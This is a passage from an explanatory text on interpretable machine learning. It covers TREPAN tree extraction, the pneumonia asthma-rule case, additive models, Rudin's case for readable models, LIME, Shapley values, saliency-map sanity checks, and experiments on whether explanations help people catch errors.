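where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 30% of cases and agrees on 80% of them scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. One that receives 5% and agrees on half scores only 0.025, so TREPAN extends the first. A branch stops growing when nearly all its cases belong to one class, and the whole tree stops when it reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

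Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data. The first three numeric columns show how often each model was right on new cases, and the last shows how often TREPAN's tree agreed with the network.

| Problem | Network | C4.5 tree | TREPAN tree | Agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
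| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, although the difference on gene promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average and C4.5 needed 155. Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they measured only the size of the trees and did not ask anyone to use them.

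The invented cases are also a weakness because TREPAN drew each input separately and could combine values that never occur together in real patients. Some of the tree's questions may therefore reflect how the network handles unrealistic cases.

### What fidelity leaves out

In this literature, fidelity is the percentage of cases on which the extracted model's output matches the network's. If a bank tests an extracted tree on 1,000 applicants and the tree's output matches the network's for 940 of them, its fidelity is 94%.

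For the other 60 applicants, the tree contradicts the network's decision. If the network refused one of them a loan, the tree would approve it, and the bank would have no explanation to give her. The 60 may also have something in common. If they all belong to a group of 100 newcomers to the bank, the tree's fidelity is 40% for newcomers and 100% for everyone else.

A tree can also have high fidelity and explain very little. If the network approves 950 of the 1,000 applicants, a tree that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals. Even when the two models agree, their reasons may differ. The network might have refused someone because of her postcode and the tree because of her debt. Fidelity is therefore weaker than faithfulness, and a court or regulator that received the tree would be examining a substitute for the model that made the decisions.

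Browne and Swift write in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that researchers rarely mention rule extraction now that networks have many layers, but use similar methods under other names, such as knowledge distillation, which uses a large network to train a simpler model. Other methods that grew out of rule extraction, such as LIME, imitate the network only for inputs close to a single case. Browne and Swift also object to the whole approach, asking why anyone should use the network if a simpler model captures its decisions.

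TREPAN's results suggest that one could train a network, extract a tree from it, and then use the tree instead. The heart-disease tree was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than its network but almost 11 points more accurate than the tree that C4.5 had learned from the data alone. If a hospital made its decisions with the extracted tree, its fidelity to the network would no longer matter to patients, because the tree would be the actual rule. Craven also tried to skip the extraction step with an algorithm that learned small networks with few connections, which he hoped people could read directly.

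### The pneumonia study

People often tell a story about tanks to show how a network can go wrong unnoticed, but the writer Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions of it, could not trace it to a real experiment. In the story, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, and the network does very well in tests but fails in the field. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and those without in another, so the network had learned to detect the weather. The versions disagree about details such as whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud.

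The pneumonia study involved the same kind of mistake and is much better documented. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including a neural network, a rule learner and the standard statistical method of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.

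The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The researchers used 9,847 cases for training and 4,352 for testing. They used each model to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients had died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. When the models selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died.

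*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the rule learner. One of its rules classed patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. When the researchers treated all errors as equally bad, the rules were 89.9% accurate but classed almost everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When the researchers treated wrongly classing a patient as low risk as 30 times worse than the opposite error, accuracy fell to 44.6%. The rules then classed 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 15 died, a death rate of 1%, which was about what the project's doctors wanted.

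Ambrosino and colleagues also warned that every patient in the data had been hospitalized, so the model could learn only who survives with hospital treatment. Using it to decide whom to send home meant assuming that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project, which Rich Caruana had worked on, where a rule learner produced the rule that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

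Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data from the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

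The team nevertheless judged the network too risky to try on patients. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, though they report no direct test. The team knew several ways to repair that error, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they could not find out what else needed repair. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively and the women did well, a network could learn that pregnancy makes pneumonia less dangerous. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

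Readability helped because the readers were doctors, who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and so thought the rule looked wrong. A programmer without that knowledge might have taken it for a discovery. The choice of what to predict also mattered. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, later had models predict severe complications and admission to intensive care as well as death. With that target, an asthmatic patient who survived because of intensive care would no longer count as low-risk.

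### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer type of readable model. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve, reads a score off each curve and adds the scores up:

total score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

The curves can take any shape, whereas ordinary logistic regression fits a straight line for each input. Caruana and colleagues also allowed some terms that depend on two inputs at once, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each of these terms as a coloured map. The bank's loan formula has the same structure, and its penalty for newcomers with a missed payment is a two-input term.

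The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs. To turn the total score into a probability of death, one calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about the patient is neutral, the score is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30%. For a 40-year-old with no fever, the age curve subtracts about 0.27, which gives a risk of about 8%. A doctor can see how much each fact contributed without a separate explanation.

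The additive models were also accurate. Random forests and LogitBoost, which combine large numbers of decision trees, are much harder to read.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

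The new model contained the asthma pattern again, but in a graph that anyone could inspect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had not noticed the lung disease or chest pain patterns, even though some of its models were readable.

The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers investigated, they found no patients in that range, because the database had recorded every normal or missing value as zero. Those zeros accounted for 91% of patients.

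An expert can correct the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. To redraw the term, the expert has to use medical knowledge to decide how much asthma should raise the score, because the data contain no untreated asthmatic patients. The correction might make the model look worse in tests, since the test patients had received the same intensive care. Someone reviewing the model later would need to know who made the change and why, just as a reader of MYCIN's rules needed to know why a rule included an age limit for children.

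Deleting a term may also leave part of the pattern in the model. Wheezing, for example, was also recorded and could carry some of the same information as asthma. Caruana and colleagues caution that the curves show correlations and that a curve can change shape when someone adds or removes another input. Their model for predicting return to hospital had more than 4,000 terms. They could show the six that contributed most to one patient's risk, but the model was readable only in a loose sense, since nobody would follow the whole calculation by hand.

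### Rudin's argument

Caruana (2017) told an audience that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a more general case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical care, organisations should use readable models instead of opaque models with explanations attached.

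Her central argument is that a separate explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to an opaque model, because if it were, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader usually cannot tell which. Someone who can trust the explanation only some of the time has limited reason to trust it or the model.

Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted a simpler model to its scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin replied that this did not establish that COMPAS itself used race, since the scores might depend on age and criminal history in a way the simpler model could not capture. She also pointed out that COMPAS draws on more than 100 pieces of information, so a typing error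 could change a defendant's score without anyone noticing.

Rudin and her colleagues had developed a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of rules. On data from Broward County in Florida, it predicted a new arrest within two years if the defendant was:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

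The list predicted no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check the list in a few seconds and point out if the court had his age wrong.

She also had a theoretical reason to expect such models to exist. A limited set of data usually supports many different models about equally well, which is known as predictive multiplicity. If these good models are numerous and varied, at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model is therefore plausible but not guaranteed, and finding one may take a great deal of computing.

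Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Rudin also proposed a milder rule, which would require organisations that sell opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Either rule would shift the burden of proof from the defendant, who now has to show that a secret score is unreliable, to the company, which would have to show that the secrecy or complexity has some benefit.

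### Does readability cost accuracy?

The older evidence depends heavily on the choice of readable model. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, networks beat C4.5's trees on all four problems, and by 13.5 percentage points on heart disease. But trees are only one kind of readable model, and Craven and Shavlik also let their procedure choose networks with no hidden units. These are little more than weighted sums, so a winning "network" was not necessarily very opaque. In the pneumonia project, giving up the network reduced performance slightly for the 14,199 patients and considerably on the other dataset, where logistic regression had an AUC 0.09 lower.

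Additive models have narrowed the difference for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 such datasets, using 68,500 runs. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data of this kind. A particular hospital or bank would still have to make the comparison on its own data, because an average over public datasets may not hold there.

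Opaque methods for tabular data have also improved. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* (2025) that TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed the leading tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. If it also outperforms additive models by a similar margin, choosing a readable model may again mean a noticeable loss of accuracy on small datasets, which are common in medicine.

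How much accuracy is worth giving up for a more readable model depends on what people do with the readability. Doctors who use it to find an error like the asthma rule may save more patients than the more accurate model would have. Experiments on whether people catch such errors have had mixed results.

### Objections to relying on readable models

A readable model can still rest on misleading data. Anyone can see that the Florida list counts previous offences, but the list does not show whether police were more likely to arrest some people than others for the same behaviour. The asthma rule was also readable, but correcting it took knowledge about hospitals that was not in the data. Rudin claimed only that people can find faults more easily in readable models, not that these models are automatically fair or correct.

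Companies also have a financial reason to prefer opacity. Rudin acknowledged that a firm would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone could copy. Readable models can take more work to build, because experts have to examine them and decide which patterns make sense. If a firm keeps even a simple formula secret, its readability doesn't help a refused applicant.

Images and text are the hardest cases for readable models. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) describes how decision trees had already fallen behind other methods for modelling language by 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet easily beat its competitors at recognising objects in photographs. An additive model works for pneumonia because doctors understand inputs such as temperature and age. But the inputs for a photograph are millions of numbers giving the brightness of individual pixels, and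 a reader would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel.

Rudin thought researchers could make image models readable too. Her group built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, so it can show which training picture has a similar head. A person can follow that comparison, but the network still computes resemblance through many layers of learned weights, and it may match two heads because of the lighting when the viewer assumes the beaks were similar.

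## Scoring which inputs mattered in a trained model

After AlexNet's win in 2012, deep neural networks became the standard tool for photographs, speech and text, where readable models had always been weakest. Researchers therefore returned to post hoc explanations, which are added afterwards to a model that people can't read directly. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its part in the output. A bank could use it to tell a refused applicant how much her income, debt and missed payment each counted against her. The scores depend on choices made by the person calculating them, although they look as definite as the terms of an additive model. Some popular methods also barely respond to what the model has learned.

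### The DARPA programme

Much of the early money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper, but reports that it became popular among researchers only after DARPA published its plans.

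The programme's managers knew about the earlier work on expert systems and thought it had fallen short. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and that symbolic systems had also proved too brittle for the real world. DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered deep networks to learn features people could name, and others worked on readable models. A third strategy, which DARPA called model induction, was to experiment with any model's inputs without looking inside it and infer a simpler model from the results, as TREPAN had done in the 1990s.

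Gunning and Aha also published a graph in which the most accurate methods were the least explainable. They labelled it "notional" because it was not based on measurements. Later comparisons of additive models on tabular data do not support this pattern as a general rule.

DARPA wanted explanations for the person using the system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of the system's recommendations to report or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. It judged success by whether explanations helped these users, and its user studies had 12,700 participants, according to slides hosted by the National Academies. None of these users is in the position of the refused loan applicant. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) make a related criticism of the whole field in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, arguing that XAI researchers treat transparency as a goal in itself, while the law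 treats it as a means to other things, including accountability.

### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in 2016. Gunning and Aha gave it as their example of model induction. "Local" means that LIME explains a single decision, and "model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model.

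LIME begins by making many altered versions of the case. For a table it changes some of the values, for a text it deletes words, and for a photograph it blanks out patches. It then runs the model on every version and records the outputs. Finally, it fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the versions most like the original case most heavily. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

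Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where z is an altered version, f is the real model and π(z) is the weight that z receives for its closeness to the original. The weights inside g are the explanation.

The applicant whom the bank refused scores 40 with both the missed payment and the lack of history. Removing either or both, with everything else unchanged, raises her score to 60. No weighted sum of these two yes-or-no facts can reproduce all four results, because the penalty applies only when both are present. If LIME counts the four versions of her equally, the best fit gives each fact −10 and predicts a score of 45 for the applicant herself. If LIME instead gives a version with one change a tenth of the original's weight, and a version with two changes a hundredth, each fact gets about −18.

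Both answers are correct solutions to the problem LIME defines. Whoever runs LIME has to decide how quickly the weight should fall with distance, because the bank's formula does not determine it. With more inputs, LIME can try only a random sample of the possible versions, so two runs on the same applicant may also differ unless the sample is large.

### Shapley values

A second approach borrows from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they had won together when some had contributed more than others. In feature attribution, the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference case's score.

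The reference is an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10, no missed payments and a history with the bank. Her score is 30 + 50 − 5 = 75, so there are 35 points to account for. We replace her details with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and note how much the score changes each time. These changes depend on the order of the replacements, so we repeat the process for every possible order and average the changes for each detail.

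Four inputs can come in 24 orders. Income always lowers the score by 10 and debt always lowers it by 5, whenever their turn comes. The missed payment lowers it by 20 in the 12 orders where the lack of history is already in place, and by nothing in the other 12, so its average is −10. The lack of history also gets −10. The four scores are:

- income: −10
- debt: −5
- missed payment: −10
- no history with the bank: −10

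They add up to −35, the whole distance from 75 to 40.

The general formula for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The second bracket is the change in score when j is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For the missed payment, the sets that contain the lack of history have shares of 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24. These add up to one half, and half of −20 is −10.

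Shapley's method is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Inputs that make the same difference in every combination must get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference must get zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sum of theirs. These conditions are partly conventions, though people often cite the method's uniqueness as a reason to trust the scores. The bank's formula assigns 20 points to a combination of two facts, but it doesn't assign 10 to each. The equal split comes from the condition that inputs making the same difference get the same score, since the formula treats the two facts alike.

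Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every set of inputs, which means 16 sets for the four inputs in the loan example and more than a million for 20 inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made the idea practical in 2017 with SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". One version, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does, but it counts some sets more than others in the fit so that the answer approaches the Shapley values. Faster versions use the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

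### Choosing the reference

Shapley values explain the difference between the applicant's case and a reference case, so the applicant's scores change when the reference changes. Every row in the table explains the same refusal using the same formula.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Debt | Missed payment | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 10, no missed payment, has a history | 75 | −10 | −5 | −10 | −10 |
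| The same, but no history | 75 | −10 | −5 | −20 | 0 |
| The same as the first, but with a missed payment | 75 | −10 | −5 | 0 | −20 |
| Income 30, debt 20, no missed payment, has a history | 50 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

In the second row, the missed payment is assigned the whole penalty because the applicant and the reference are both new to the bank, so their lack of history doesn't differ. In the third row, both have missed a payment, so the lack of history is assigned the whole penalty. Compared with the last reference, a customer the bank only just approved, the applicant's income counts in her favour.

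If the bank would rather not discuss its treatment of newcomers, it can compare her with another newcomer and tell her that her lack of history contributed nothing to her score. Because the arithmetic in every row is right, an auditor who recalculated the scores would find no mistake. The auditor would have to ask who chose the reference and why, and then try others, to notice the problem. A regulator could also fix the reference in advance, for instance as the typical approved customer, so that the organisation under scrutiny does not choose it.

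In practice, SHAP usually averages over a set of real cases instead of using one reference person. Somebody still has to choose the set, and the results will differ depending on whether it contains all customers, approved customers or recent applicants. The averaging also mixes one person's details with another's, and the resulting combinations, like TREPAN's invented cases, can describe people who could not exist.

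Another definition of v(S) avoids impossible people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines v(S) as the model's average output among people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. Under this definition, an input can get a nonzero value even if the model ignores it. If people in the applicant's postcode have low incomes, their average loan score is also low, so postcode gets a negative value even though it isn't in the formula. These values are useful for finding out which facts predict the bank's decisions, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which facts the bank uses.

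### Gradient maps for images

A photograph has too many pixels to test every combination, but an engineer with access to a network's weights can calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This quantity is the gradient, written ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class such as "bird" and x is the input. Training already uses a similar calculation, so computing the gradients for all the pixels takes little more work than running the network once. A saliency map displays these gradients as a picture, in which bright areas mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

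For the loan formula, the gradient is +1 for income and −0.5 for debt for every applicant. It shows how another thousand in income or debt would change the result, but not how the applicant's income compares with anyone else's.

The gradient can also be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. Once a network is certain that it has a bird in front of it, a slightly brighter beak changes nothing. The method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, often a black image, to the real one:

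score = (x − baseline) × the average gradient along the path

For the loan, with the first reference as the baseline, the method gives −10 for income and −5 for debt. If the two yes-or-no facts can take any value between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 20 times their product, each fact gets −10, the same as its Shapley value. The scores depend on the baseline, as Shapley values do. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

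Other versions try to make the maps clearer. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the picture. GradCAM works with a late layer of the network, where each number covers a whole region, so it produces a coarse patch of colour. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the layers, which gives very sharp outlines.

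### Testing the maps on ruined networks

The sharp outlines turned out to be misleading. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map meant to show what a network has learned should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including one that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they made new maps and measured how similar they were to the originals.

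The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when the network was producing nonsense. The maps that barely changed also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without any training.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of these labels, but on new pictures the networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it.

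For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, randomising the top layers soon left the maps' positive and negative values unrelated to the originals, but the outline of the bird was still visible. Both methods multiply the gradients by the picture, so the picture remains visible whatever the gradients are. A viewer might easily take the outline for evidence that the bird had influenced the network's output.

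*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed. It points out that the result depends on the pictures used, since a sound map and a useless one will both mark the object if there is only one in view. Its own test used pictures with two objects, a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The right answer was therefore known, and the maps marked the correct object and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation can evidently reflect what a network has learned in some settings, but someone looking at an ordinary photograph cannot tell whether this is one of them.

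### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often found that the methods gave conflicting results for the same decision. One described an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

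The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. One measure of agreement was the share of top inputs that two methods had in common, so methods that shared three of their top five inputs scored 0.6. Stricter measures also required the shared inputs to have the same rank or sign.

One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom the COMPAS program had scored. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five inputs were most important, but any two lists of five chosen from seven inputs must share at least three. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

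For photographs, how closely the methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution, and the two often conflict. The loan applicant's income has a gradient of +1, because more income would help her, and a Shapley value of −10, because she earns less than the reference. Both numbers are right, even though their signs differ. Krishna and colleagues found the same division: plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs did not agree with each other.

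In practice, people present one set of numbers as "the reasons", even though another method may give different ones. In a further study, 25 researchers and engineers each saw five pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They most often preferred KernelSHAP. In 86% of the responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Bank staff who choose this way could pick the most convenient explanation without intending to deceive anyone. A company can also deliberately build a model so that its use of an input such as race does not show up in LIME or SHAP explanations.

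### What the scores cannot determine

The tests above concern particular methods, but Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a whole class of them, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Methods in this class meet two of Shapley's conditions: the scores add up to the total (completeness), and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores (linearity).

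Suppose a loan score depends only on income. The reference earns 50 thousand and scores 75, while the applicant earns 40 thousand and scores 65. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between the scores, −10. The score might rise steadily by one point for each extra thousand, or it might dip just above 40 thousand before climbing to 75. The attribution is −10 in both cases, even though earning an extra thousand would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second.

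Anyone who sees only the −10 has to answer the same way for both models. If they say "more income would help" with probability p, they are right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the two models, they are right half the time, the same as if they tossed a coin.

The theorem generalises this. Consider any rule that uses such scores to decide whether a model has some property close to the case in question. The rule's sensitivity is how often it detects the property when the model has it, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that the property is absent, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

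sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and random guessing already achieves 1. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with suitable behaviour further away, which neural networks easily satisfy. The reference values also have to lie outside the small range that the question is about.

This result describes the worst case, so SHAP may still do better than a coin flip on some networks. It also does not apply if one already knows that the model is simple. Someone who knew that the loan score was a straight line could work out the slope from the −10. But people most want explanations for the models they know least about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing the model directly. To find out whether an extra thousand would help, the bank can run the model with an income of 41.

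Giving every input its own score has another limitation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores cannot represent even some very simple functions when the inputs matter as a group, but that scores for groups can. The loan penalty is an example. "Missed payment and no history with the bank: −20" reports the rule correctly without splitting the 20 between the two inputs. In a large model, the difficulty is finding out which inputs belong together.

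### Finding faults during development

Attribution has worked better for the engineers who build a model. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to examine an older type of image classifier that was good at recognising horses. For many of the horse pictures, the map was brightest in a corner, over a line of text naming the photograph's source. The training pictures of horses often had this text, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. When the researchers pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

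This is the same mistake as in the story of the tanks, but here there is good evidence that it happened. A network would do well on ordinary tests if the test pictures had the same flaw as the training pictures, so a map may be the first sign that anything is wrong. Scores can also reveal errors in data. If a hospital's records used zero for every missing heart rate, as the pneumonia records did, a surprisingly large score for heart rate would give an engineer a reason to check that column.

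An engineer can also tolerate an unreliable method better than an applicant can. If the map points to a corner of the picture, he can cover that corner and see whether the output changes, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. The refused applicant has no access to the model, so she cannot test the bank's explanation. However, engineers cannot use maps to rule out faults. A map may look normal even when the model relies on a shortcut, and if the map does look odd, a person still has to notice. The LIME paper's demonstration with huskies and wolves was meant to test whether people would.

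Even a score that is faithful to the model is easy to misread as a fact about the world. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income with a regional cost-of-living allowance included, and also records the allowance separately. The allowance is unrelated to repayment, but income without it predicts repayment, so a good model would subtract it. An attribution method would then give the allowance a substantial score. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. An engineer who dropped it because it seemed irrelevant would make the model worse, and a manager who saw its score might wrongly conclude that people with high allowances are bad risks.

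### Work since 2025

Recent work has turned to proving the limits of these scores and to methods that average over several models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim to prove that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. Collinear inputs rise and fall together, as annual income and monthly salary do. A network can rely on either one and predict equally well. If the bank retrains the network, the weight may shift from one input to the other, which reverses their ranking but hardly changes the predictions.

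They propose training many models and averaging the SHAP scores, so that the two inputs come out about equal. The three are independent researchers and their paper is a preprint, but they checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. Lean cannot check whether their definitions fit what practitioners need. An averaged score also describes a family of possible models, but the decision to refuse the applicant came from only one of them.

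Popoola and Sheppard draw the strongest conclusion for accountability, arguing that no post hoc method can certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. Certification would require knowing what the model would have done if a person's group, and everything that follows from it, had been different. Observed data cannot show this without causal assumptions. They sketch a proof and describe the barrier as permanent. If they are right, a bank that shows a regulator equal SHAP scores for men and women has not shown that it treats them alike. The regulator would need access to the model to run its own experiments, and would need to state and defend its own assumptions about how sex affects income, debt and the other inputs.

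## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Organisations often have a person review an AI system's output before a final decision is made. A bank officer may have to approve each refusal, and a judge may see a risk score before ruling on bail. Many laws and policies require this, on the assumption that a person who sees the system's reasons will notice when it is wrong. Teach and Shortliffe's survey recorded only what physicians wanted, but researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments with thousands of people. Explanations can expose a fault in a model as a whole. In most experiments, though, they have not helped people tell good advice from bad in individual cases, and they help mainly when they make an answer easier to check.

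### Huskies and wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME and tested it on a classifier that was deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. Its training set was 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten new photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of the picture that had most influenced each answer.

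| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without explanations, and the study had no comparison group to test this. The students also knew from their courses that classifiers can learn shortcuts.

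In another experiment in the same paper, people with no training in machine learning had to choose between two text classifiers. One had the better test score (94.0% against 88.6%) but did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). After reading explanations of a few decisions, most people chose the classifier that worked better on the new pages.

In both experiments, people judged a classifier as a whole. But a bank officer or doctor usually works with a system her organisation has already chosen, and has to decide whether to accept its advice about one person.

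### Readable models and large mistakes

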